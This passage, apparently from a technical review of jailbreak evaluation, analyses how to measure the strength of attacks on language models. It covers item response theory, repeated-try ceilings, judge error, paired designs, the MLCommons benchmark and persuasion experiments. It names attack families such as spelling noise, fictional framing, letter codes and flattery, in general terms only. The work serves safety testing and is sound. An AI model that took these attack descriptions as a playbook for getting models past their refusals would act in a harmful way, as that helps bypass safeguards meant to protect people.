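Rasch's main claim was that his formula allows comparisons between people that don't depend on which questions they answered. He called this specific objectivity. The argument carries over to attacks in one step. With a at 1, the logit of a safe response is θ − b − δ_A under attack A and θ − b − δ_B under attack B. Subtracting the first from the second gives

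(θ − b − δ_B) − (θ − b − δ_A) = δ_A − δ_B

The robustness of the model and the difficulty of the request both cancel out of the difference between the two attacks. Apart from sampling error, a team that tests the attacks on a weak model with blunt requests should find the same difference as a team that tests them on a strong model with subtle requests.

Suppose attack A has a strength of 2 and attack B a strength of 1. On a request of difficulty 0, a model with robustness 3 responds safely 73% of the time under A and 88% under B. A model with robustness 0 responds safely 12% of the time under A and 27% under B. For both models, the odds of a safe response are e, or about 2.7, times higher under B. The model's robustness cancels out of this ratio within a single request, but not when success rates are averaged over requests of unequal difficulty, as the example of requests split between the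 ceiling and the floor showed.

With unequal discriminations, the difference in logits becomes a(δ_A − δ_B). The model's robustness still cancels, but the request's discrimination, a, remains. The same two attacks now differ by a factor of 1.6 in the odds on a request with a discrimination of 0.5, and by a factor of 7.4 on one with a discrimination of 2. A team that used requests with high discrimination would therefore report a much larger advantage for attack A than a team that used requests with low discrimination. Both teams would still agree on which attack is stronger, because a is always positive, and they could recover δ_A − δ_B by dividing the difference in logits by a, if they had good estimates of a.

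Followers of Rasch regard unequal discrimination as a fault in the test. According to Truong and Koyejo, they hold that a question that doesn't fit the formula measures something else, and that the tester should remove it. The opposing school prefers to keep the question and estimate its discrimination. Removing questions gives a cleaner measure of attack strength, but on a safety test the discarded requests may include some of the most dangerous. If discrimination varied tenfold, the tester would also have to discard a great many requests.

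### How much one response reveals

None of these formulas can create information that the responses lack. Fisher information measures how much a response narrows down θ. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the response. The slope is aP(1 − P), where P is the chance of a safe response, and the variance is P(1 − P), so

I = (aP(1 − P))² ÷ (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

A steep slope helps because slightly different values of θ then predict clearly different responses. A large variance hurts because chance can hide the difference. Information from independent responses adds up, and the standard error of θ, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate, is

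SE = 1/√(total information)

For requests with a discrimination of 1, the information falls quickly as the model's robustness moves away from the difficulty of the requests:

| θ − b | Chance of a safe response | Information per request | Standard error from 100 requests | Requests needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 | 128 |
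| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 239 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 | 554 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 | 1,416 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.23 | 3,761 |

A request that is four units too easy or too hard provides about a fourteenth as much information as a well-matched one. Higher discrimination helps only when the request's difficulty is close to the model's position on the scale. A request with a discrimination of 2 provides four times as much information as an ordinary one when the model is exactly at the request's difficulty, but about a third less when the model is two units away.

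The loss is serious for estimates of attack strength, which depend on one measurement with the attack and one without. Consider an attack of strength 1.5 and a model four units above the difficulty of 100 requests. The attack raises the model's compliance from 1.8% to 7.6%. The standard errors are 0.75 without the attack and 0.38 with it, which combine to 0.84. A 95% interval around the true strength would run from about −0.1 to 3.1, so the tester could not rule out that the attack does nothing. The model also has about a one-in-six chance of refusing all 100 unmodified requests, which would leave its baseline with no finite estimate.

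The standard error of δ is 0.30 with 100 requests on which the model starts 0.75 above the difficulty and ends 0.75 below it. Testers would need nearly eight times as many of the poorly matched requests to get the same standard error, so they have good reason to match requests to the model.

These standard errors assume that the tester already knows the difficulty of each request. Estimating that difficulty requires responses from many models, preferably ones whose robustness is close to it. Asking the same model again reduces noise but, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, doesn't add an independent test-taker.

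### More than one kind of robustness

If each model has a single θ, its handling of direct requests should predict its resistance to attacks. Maple and colleagues treat the two as related but separate properties. They note that a developer can train a model to reject anything that resembles a known jailbreak, even when the request itself is harmless. Such a model would resist attacks much better than its handling of direct requests would predict.

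Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several traits. The version in the Stanford chapter has two:

P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

The chapter uses θ₁ for ordinary accuracy and θ₂ for resistance to attacks, but θ₁ could equally stand for the handling of direct harmful requests. Each request has a separate discrimination for each trait. Because the formula adds the traits, a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. Psychometricians call such traits compensatory, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the face is hard to see. Similarly, a model might refuse a disguised request because it detects the disguise or because it is cautious about the whole subject.

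In the simplest case, every discrimination is 1, direct requests depend only on θ₁, and attacked requests depend only on θ₂. The attack then lowers the logit of a safe response by δ + θ₁ − θ₂. For a model with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0.5, an attack with δ = 1 lowers the logit by 2.5. If the study has only one attack, this is the same as letting δ vary by model. With several attacks it is more restrictive, because θ₁ − θ₂ adds the same amount to the effect of every attack on a given model, so the attacks must rank in the same order for every model.

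Stewart and colleagues provide some evidence for separate traits. HarmBench contains direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The estimated traits for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, which is high but still allows some models to do well on one kind and poorly on the other. After they removed the copyright requests, two traits still predicted held-back responses slightly better than a single trait did, in all five random splits of the data. They caution that this doesn't establish two distinct properties. The embedded requests are not attacked versions of the direct ones, so the result is only indirect evidence about attacks.

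Zhang and colleagues found that one trait was enough for their main set of requests, where the leading factor was 7.4 times as large as the next. In a second set it was 3.3 times as large, barely above their cutoff of 3. Whether one θ is adequate seems to depend on the mix of requests, so testers have to check it for each new set.

Adding traits also makes the scale harder to determine, because the tester can rotate the axes as well as move the zero without changing any prediction. Stewart and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning requests to traits in advance.

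*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that Rasch's formula and the two-parameter version both put the models in the same order of safety on every request. Its method lets that order vary by giving each model and each request a position in a shared space, where the distance between a model and a request alters the chance of success. An attack could be added to this formula as a shift that moves a request closer to some models and further from others, but its strength would then have a direction as well as a size.

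## Published attack comparisons re-examined

Researchers can compare the strength of attacks only if they measure success rates in comparable ways, and many published comparisons fail this test. In a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues checked several well-known comparisons against their two conditions, that the quantities being compared are comparable and that they are measured accurately. Most of their cases involve Llama 2, a model from 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to today's models, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

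Published success rates are usually reproducible. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 attacks from the papers that introduced them, and ran each under its paper's own settings. The new rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and the extremes were −16 and +20. The average slightly overstates how well the attacks reproduced, because the team reworked an attack when its rate came out more than 10 points too low but not when it came out too high. Even so, the problems with published comparisons seem to come mostly from comparing rates measured under different conditions.

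### Unequal numbers of tries

One published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies how randomly the model picks its words, and 31% for an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The first attack collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. The second attack optimised its string over 500 rounds but then collected only one response per request.

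Extra tries can easily produce the gap between 31% and 89%. If the rival had a 31% chance on every request, six independent tries would bring it to 89%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the rival would probably need more than six tries, but it might well need fewer than 392. Even an attack with a 0.6% chance on every request would reach about 90% in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the 89% attack, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, so the rival may be stronger when both attacks get the same number of tries. They suggest a fairer test that would also judge 392 of the 500 intermediate versions that the rival produces.

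The evaluation of 17 attacks described earlier gave each attack about 50 tries per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests scored 31% with one try and the best attack scored 88%, so the attack multiplied the odds of success by 16. With 50 tries, the unmodified requests reached 83%. Compared with that score, the attack multiplied the odds by about 1.5, ignoring the difference in judges. Most of the other attacks scored below 60% on this model, so repeating the unmodified request 50 times appears to have worked better than they did.

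Both comparisons would be unfair even if every success rate were near 50%, so a ceiling effect is not the cause. But the extra tries also raised the rates to between 83% and 89%, where a strong attack can score only slightly higher than a weaker one that was given more tries.

### Why repeated tries lead to a ceiling

If an attack's chance *p* of success in a single try is above zero, its chance of at least one success in *K* tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, approaches 100% as *K* grows. An attack that has some chance of working on each request will therefore reach the ceiling if the tester allows enough tries.

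How fast the average gets there depends on how *p* varies between requests. The three sets of requests below all have an average success rate of 10% on a single try:

| Tries per request | Every request at 10% | Evenly spread from 0% to 20% | One in ten at 91%, the rest at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

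A tester who allowed ten tries would conclude that the attack was more than three times as effective on the first set as on the last. At 1,000 tries, all three sets give similar results, though the evenly spread set is slightly behind because it includes a few requests whose chance of success is almost zero.

Such hard-to-break requests shape the whole curve at high numbers of tries. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attacks on several models with 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, it shrank much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of tries. The researchers prove that this happens when the distribution of *p* across requests follows a power law near zero. The evenly spread set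 is a simple case, in which raising the number of tries from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of unbroken requests from 5% to 0.5%. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries. With no hard-to-break requests to slow the average, its success rate rose faster than a power law.

Stanford AIMS Lab attributes the spread of *p* to differences in request difficulty. Attacks keep failing on the requests that are easiest for the model to refuse. A success rate over hundreds of tries therefore depends heavily on how many of these requests the test contains, and few papers report that number.

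Researchers can also predict the curve from the spread of *p*. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) described the spread with a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate straight into the formula gave an average error of 12 points, because that method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed.

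The spread can also change which attack has the higher success rate. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes spelling was initially less successful than one that adds a generated string to the request, but was more successful by 15 tries. Comparing the attacks at only one number of tries would not have shown this reversal.

Nguyen and colleagues produced a larger reversal on Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request first scored 64%, against 32% for one that hides the request in a fictional scenario. They then gave the fictional attack five responses instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which reduced its responses from as many as 25 to five. The fictional attack then led by 66% to 16%. All four rates are well away from the ceiling and the floor, so the reversal is due to the change in procedure.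 The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tries, because the rewriting attack also lost four of its starting points. The fictional attack's rise only to 66% fits requests varying in difficulty, since five independent tries would have raised its score to about 85% if every request had started with a 32% chance of success.

Most of the gain from repetition may come early, as the requests with a high *p* succeed within the first few tries. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that a substantial part of the increase came between small and moderate numbers of samples. A curve of success against number of tries is therefore more useful for comparing attacks than its end point.

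### Requests that break no rule

Like extra tries, requests that a model is allowed to answer can bring the success rate close to its maximum before an attack has any effect. The evaluation of 17 attacks used ten requests in each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. It reported that attacks in the political activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy and found that an answer would clearly break it for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two.

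Many of the requests are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write talking points for a speech in favour of a policy. A model that answers "yes, which policy?" has broken no rule. Llama 3 refused the one request whose answer would have been a clear violation, so the category's average could easily hide that refusal.

Harmless requests narrow the scale by a simple rule. Suppose that a share *m* of the requests is harmless and the model always answers them. The measured rate is then

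*m* + (1 − *m*) × the rate on the harmful requests

If 40% of the requests are harmless and the model always complies with them, an attack that raises compliance with the harmful ones from 0% to 50% raises the measured rate from 40% to 70%. The attack's 50-point effect then appears as 30 points. This is a ceiling effect, but it is caused by the choice of requests rather than the weakness of the model. Reading the requests and removing the harmless ones fixes the problem. Choosing requests by their success rates alone could make it worse, since ambiguous requests often get mixed responses.

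Comparisons between categories have a related weakness. Testers often conclude that a model is more vulnerable to one category of request, such as adult content, than to another, such as hate speech, because the first has a higher success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty, so one might be much harder than the other. The comparison makes sense if both sets are samples of what people really ask, but it then measures how often each kind of harm occurs in use.

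### How judge error narrows the scale

A judge's mistakes compress the results in much the same way. The earlier formula for the measured rate, in which α is the true success rate and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, can be rearranged:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The measured success rate is a linear function of the true rate, with a slope of TPR − FPR. If the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes, the slope is 0.8. Measured rates then range only from 10% to 90%, and the measured difference between any two rates is a fifth smaller than the true difference.

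Converting the measured rates to logits doesn't restore the lost differences. It makes the loss uneven, as the same attack of 1.5 logits at three baselines illustrates:

| True rates, without and with attack | Measured rates | Measured shift in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 8.4% | 11.6% and 16.7% | 0.42 |
| 50% and 81.8% | 50% and 75.4% | 1.12 |
| 95% and 98.8% | 86% and 89.1% | 0.28 |

With this judge, the attack's measured strength is three quarters of its true strength in the middle of the scale and less than a fifth near the ceiling. A tester who relied on the logits would wrongly conclude that the attack was four times as strong on the middle model as on the weak one.

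Real judges vary widely in how much they shrink measured differences in attack success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on human-labelled responses, including a set of 330 with 73 successes and no outright refusals. The published figures for this set imply that the best judge, JADES, caught 92% of the successes and counted 4% of the failures as successes, while the judge from JailbreakBench, a common attack test, caught 75% and miscounted 12%. JADES would therefore shrink differences by about an eighth, and the JailbreakBench judge by more than a third. Both should do better in ordinary testing, where many failures are easily recognised refusals.

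A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would count an attack as successful on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if every try had failed. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, whereas real mistakes probably cluster on certain requests. Their experiment with unmodified requests suggests that the problem is still serious. After 100 tries per request on Llama 2, the success rate was 50% according to Qwen3-30B, 80% according to a trained classifier and 100% according to the keyword judge. An informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%, so the ceiling came from the keyword judge's mistakes rather than the model's behaviour.

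*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for false successes on a larger scale. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had classed as harmful, some of them from an attack that tries up to 10,000 variants of a request. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful (its printed percentages are the wrong way round). The paper's conclusion that judges do little better than a coin flip on attacked models is too harsh as a general verdict, because the sample contains only responses that one judge had already classed as harmful. Its finding that error rates differ between attacks and between target models matters more for comparisons.

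A judge that makes the same kinds of error throughout a comparison shrinks differences but keeps single-try success rates in the right order, while one whose errors vary can change the order. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. A ceiling did not cause this reversal, and a better scale would not fix it, because either at least one judge is wrong about which model is safer or the two define success differently.

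The translation attack in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues has both faults. The keyword judge gave it success rates of 92%, 100% and 96% on the three models, while Qwen3-30B gave it 2%, 6% and 0%. The first set of rates is at the ceiling and the second is at the floor, so neither shows on which model translation works best. The trained classifier's average of 62.7% is far from both extremes but isn't necessarily accurate. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses that the researchers read, the model had only translated the request back into English. The classifier was more lenient than Qwen3-30B on translation but stricter on the fictional attack, where it found no successes on any model and Qwen3-30B found 37.3% on average.

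### Attacks with many settings

An attack usually has settings, such as the template that surrounds the request or the number of rewriting rounds, and papers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench. They tried nine combinations of settings for a rewriting attack and 36 for a letter code, which teaches the model a substitution alphabet. They then counted the requests for which at least one combination succeeded.

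| Attack and target model | Average setting | Best setting | All settings combined | Gap between best and all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 40% | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 75% | 93% | 18 points |
| Letter code, Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| Letter code, Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% | 33 points |
| Letter code, Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

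The ceiling limits these gaps. On Mistral-7B, the best setting of the letter code left only 19 requests unbroken, so the gap could not have been larger than 19 points, and the other settings broke all 19. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting left 83 requests unbroken, and the other settings broke 26 of them. The choice of setting therefore mattered more on Llama when measured in percentage points, but far less when measured as a share of the requests that the best setting left unbroken.

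Much of the table is unrelated to ceiling effects. The paper attributes the gaps to different settings working on different requests. But using 36 settings also gives every request 36 tries, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone. Running the best setting 36 times on each request would show how much repetition contributes. The averages also depend on which settings a researcher includes, because every useless setting lowers them.

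The letter code's 81% on Mistral-7B comes from a setting that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the model receives the harmful request in plain English after one example. Settings that scrambled letters reached at most 28%. The 81% may therefore be close to the model's baseline, and scrambling the letters may have reduced compliance, perhaps because a small model cannot read the code. Sending the same requests with no attack would show whether this is right.

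### Ceilings that remain under equal conditions

Matching the tries, requests and judge removes most of these faults, but it can't remove a ceiling effect. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on five models with the same 200 requests and judge, and allowed at most 100 tries per request. Three of the attacks use a fixed list of templates and stop after five or eight tries. On Llama 3.1 8B, six of the 11 attacks scored between 91.5% and 99%. On one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the same six ranged from 0% to 97%. Two attacks that tied at 96% on Llama scored 71% and 0% on the gpt-oss model.

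The ceiling on Llama may have hidden some differences in strength between the attacks, but at least some of the difference between the Llama and gpt-oss results comes from how the attacks work on the two models. The number of tries each attack needed gives a partial check, because it can still vary when the success rate cannot. If the ceiling were the whole explanation, the attacks that needed the fewest tries on Llama should also have done best on the gpt-oss model. The leading attack fits this pattern, since it averaged 2.5 tries on Llama and had the highest rate on the gpt-oss model. But the attack that scored 71% had been the slowest of the five for which the paper gives an average, at 27 tries. One reason the attacks may work differently, He and colleagues suggest, is that the gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform language, which gives little guidance to an attack that learns from responses.

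For the leading attack, the number of tries also separates the models. Its success rate was similar on all five, between 97% and 99.5%, but the average number of tries ranged from 2.5 to 7.1, so it needed almost three times as many tries on one model as on another.

A lead near the ceiling can also be larger than it looks in percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that searches through rewritten requests succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five tries, compared with 43.5% for an attack that makes random changes. After 100 tries, the random attack led by 96% to 91.5%. The first lead is 17 points and the second is 4.5, but their odds ratios are similar, at 2.0 and 2.2. The second lead is a difference of nine requests out of 200, though, so chance could account for a good part of it.

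Feng and colleagues found a similar narrowing of scores at 1,000 tries per request. With one judge, three attacks scored 75%, 93% and 100% on GPT-4.1-mini, a spread of 25 points, but 100%, 98% and 99% on Llama 3.1 8B, a spread of less than three. With a second, stricter judge, the Llama rates were 99%, 88% and 93%, which restored some of the spread for the same requests and model. The attack that did worst on GPT-4.1-mini did best on Llama under both judges. Its developers had trained it against a closely related Llama model, so part of that reversal is probably a real advantage against similar models.

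## Experiments that test the same requests with and without an attack

Several of the comparisons above failed because they used rates measured under different conditions. In a paired experiment, the tester sends each request to a model twice, once plain and once under attack, with the same settings and judge, and records whether the outcome changed.

Testing each request with and without the attack prevents the attack from looking strong just because the model would have answered the requests anyway. A harmless request that the model answers both times counts as no change rather than as a success. But this pairing doesn't ensure that both versions get the same number of tries, and it can't remove a ceiling, because an attack can't turn a refusal into compliance when the model already complies with the plain request.

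### What the changed pairs reveal

The difference between the compliance rates with and without the attack depends only on the requests whose outcome changes. If 60 of 200 requests change from refusal to compliance under the attack and 20 change from compliance to refusal, the compliance rate rises by 20 percentage points.

The same two counts can give the attack's strength in logits. Let p be the chance that the model complies with a plain request and q the chance that it complies under attack. The chance of a change to compliance is (1 − p)q, and the chance of a change to refusal is p(1 − q). Dividing the first by the second gives

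[q/(1 − q)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

which is the odds ratio for that request. If the attack adds the same δ logits to every request, this ratio is e^δ for all of them, however difficult they are. The ratio of the two counts therefore estimates e^δ without the distortion that comes from averaging unlike requests.

In the earlier example, half the requests sat at −4 logits and half at +4, and the average compliance rates with and without an attack of 1.5 logits gave an odds ratio of only 1.15. Out of 1,000 requests, about 46 would change from refusal to compliance and 10 from compliance to refusal. The ratio of these two counts is close to the correct odds ratio of 4.5.

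The ceiling and the floor still make the estimate less precise, because only 56 of those 1,000 requests changed. With 264 requests, a 95% interval for the attack's strength would run from about 0.2 to 2.8 logits, compared with about 1.1 to 1.9 if every request had started at even odds. The method also requires some randomness in the responses. If the model always gives the same answer to the same message, an attack that only weakens refusals never turns compliance into a refusal, and the ratio is infinite.

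### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues used a paired design for the MLCommons benchmark. They started with about 12,000 requests from MLCommons' general safety test and gave them to 12 models. They kept the requests that at least two models had answered unsafely, as evidence that these requests could draw out harmful content. In each of 11 harm categories, they then selected the 75 requests that the most models had handled safely, so that an attack would have refusals to break. Two reviewers picked 24 clear, easily transformed requests from each category, for a total of 264.

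The team tested eight models with downloadable weights. Three were small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five were larger (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). The results cover 11 single-message attacks. MLCommons keeps the attacks' identities secret so that developers can't train against them. The team had chosen each attack's settings for high success on three development models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, so the benchmark may overstate that model's weakness.

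The judge, a group of AI models, scored each response on how far it treated the harm as acceptable and how far it helped cause the harm. For most categories, a response with a top score on either scale counted as unsafe. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap. It also grades each model, mostly by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, so the benchmark uses both a difference and a ratio.

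The overall gap doesn't describe either the small or the large models well. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average slightly below zero for the five large ones if every model counts equally. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, so they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The results don't show whether these models recognised the attacks and refused, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't read.

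The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn against interpreting the decrease as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Pairing makes the two rates within each version comparable, but it doesn't make results comparable between versions.

The benchmark tabulates its before-and-after rates by category of harm, not by model. Converting some of them to odds ratios shows how much the choice of measure matters:

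| Category | Plain requests | Under attack | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 | 0.8 |

The attacks worked better on requests about non-violent crimes than on those about child sexual exploitation when measured by the difference, but the order reverses when measured by the odds ratio. Chance could account for either order, since each baseline comes from only 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models), with 17 unsafe responses for non-violent crimes and 10 for child sexual exploitation.

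The odds ratio for violent crimes is even less reliable, because its baseline of 1.6% is only three unsafe responses out of 192. With two unsafe responses, the odds ratio would have been 19, and with four it would have been 9. Either change would have moved the difference between the rates with and without the attack by only about half a percentage point. Logits remove the limits of the percentage scale, but they magnify the effect of a single response when the rate is near zero.

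A ceiling effect can't explain much of this pattern, because even sexual content, the category with the highest baseline, had 80 points of room to rise. If the attacks had multiplied the odds by 1.84 in every category, as they did overall, violent crimes would have risen by about 1 point and sexual content by about 12. Instead, violent crimes rose more than sexual content. The attacked rates in all 11 categories were between 14.8% and 22.7%, so the attack may have mattered more than the request.

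The judge may have contributed to this convergence. On a separate set of attacked responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and it reported 18.65%. It presumably does better on plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. If it wrongly flags more safe responses under attack than without one, it will raise the attacked rate in every category and make the attacks look stronger. Using the same judge for both halves of a pair doesn't cancel this error, because the attack changes the kind of response it judges.

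### One target and many attackers

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target on the same 50 requests from HarmBench. Each attacker was an AI model whose safety training the team had removed so that it wouldn't refuse to write the attacking messages. They used up to four attack methods per pair, allowed up to 25 tries per request, and kept the success rate of the best method.

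They measured the capability of attackers and targets by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The capability gap is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. An attacker that scores 62% has a gap of about 0.5 over a target that scores 50%. For each target, the team then fitted a straight line:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Here b sets the success rate of an attacker as capable as the target, and k sets how fast success grows as attackers become more capable. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, with weak attackers near 0% and strong ones near 100%.

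Any straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone is weak evidence. The fit of the lines is better evidence, and on average they explained about 64% of the variation in logits. Other ways of measuring the gap fit about as well as the logit gap. The logarithm of the ratio of exam scores explained 66%, and the plain difference in scores explained 61%. The team chose logits because they expect them to work better for future models that score near the top of the exam.

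To avoid infinite logits, the team replaced success rates of 0% and 100% with values half a success inside the limits (1% and 99% for 50 requests). This is a reasonable convention, but it gives saturated results a lot of influence. The 50th success adds 0.7 logits, while the 26th adds 0.08. It also gives every attacker that breaks all 50 requests the same score, however easily it did so. When many attackers reach a limit, the fitted line will tend to be too flat.

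The fitted lines for three targets show what happens when an attacker that equals the target gives way to one with a gap of 0.5:

| Target | Success at a gap of 0 | Success at a gap of 0.5 | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 2.4% | 3.9% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 44% | 63% | 19 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 98% | 4 | 2.9 |

The more capable attacker's advantage in percentage points is by far the largest on Vicuna, but its advantage in odds is largest on Qwen, where the ceiling keeps the percentage-point difference small. The line for Llama 2 fits poorly, so its figures are only rough.

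The slope k ranged from 0.92 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 2.31 for a small Qwen model, so the difference between two attackers, measured in logits, depends on which target they are tested on. Some of this variation may be an artefact. Several of the most robust targets had low values of k, which replacing 0% with 1% would tend to produce, and averaging over requests of unequal difficulty flattens a curve too. Panfilov and colleagues also got steeper curves with stronger attack methods, and with a second set of requests on which attacks succeeded more often.

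The fitted value of b varies even more. At a gap of zero, the lines predict 94% success on Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.4% on Llama 2 13B. The four earliest Llama models in the study were much more robust than their exam scores suggest, probably because of how their developer trained them. A tester therefore can't place attackers from different studies on one scale just by correcting for the targets' capability. The tester has to run the attackers against the same target or know the curve for each target.

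Averages can also hide the S-shaped curves for individual targets. Attackers' average success rates rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores, with no sign of levelling off. This is expected if the curves are steep in different places, so the straight line is not evidence that individual results are free of ceilings.

### Persuasion experiments

A tester can also assign conversations to the two conditions at random. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Call Me A Jerk*, asking GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They tested seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as citing an authority. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive message and a control message of similar length and tone without the persuasive element. Across 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each combination of request,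 principle and condition, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

The results for three of the principles illustrate the limits. "Reciprocity" means helping the model before making the request, "unity" means treating it as family, and "liking" means praising it.

| Principle and request | Control | Persuasion | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, insult | 12.2% | 22.5% | 10.3 | 2.1 |
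| Reciprocity, lidocaine | 85.4% | 92.3% | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Unity, insult | 2.1% | 46.5% | 44.4 | 40.5 |
| Unity, lidocaine | 29.6% | 54.2% | 24.6 | 2.8 |
| Liking, insult | 28.3% | 49.6% | 21.3 | 2.5 |
| Liking, lidocaine | 99.9% | 99.6% | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Reciprocity looks weaker on lidocaine than on the insult in percentage points, but its odds ratios on the two requests are almost equal. A shift of about 0.7 logits describes its effect well at both ends of the scale. No single shift describes the effect of unity, which was far larger on the insult by either measure. Liking appeared to fail on lidocaine only because the control message already worked 99.9% of the time. Its odds ratio of 0.2 comes from four refusals with liking and one with the control, a difference well within chance.

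The lidocaine controls also show that a baseline depends on the wording around the request, as well as on the model and the request itself. The model answered the bare question 0.7% of the time, but it answered 99.9% of the time in the control for liking, which praised humans and asked for a favour before the same question. Most of the wording that mattered was therefore in the control message, and a comparison with the bare question would have made liking look extremely powerful. A tester has to decide whether the attack is the whole message or only the persuasive element, because the two choices can give opposite results.

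Meincke and colleagues report ceiling and floor effects in a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model. They used the same messages and added five more requests, which made 49 combinations of principle and request. In 12 of these, the model complied with every control message. In another 10, it never complied, with or without persuasion. Across the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

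Leaving out the 10 floor cases makes persuasion look stronger, because a combination counted as a floor case only if persuasion also failed. Counting them as zero effects lowers the average rise from 10.4 points to 7.6. The 12 ceiling cases could not have shown a rise, however strong the persuasion was. In these cases, which are more than half of those without an effect, GPT-4o complied without persuasion, so they don't support the paper's suggestion that the pilot is a sign newer models may resist persuasion better.

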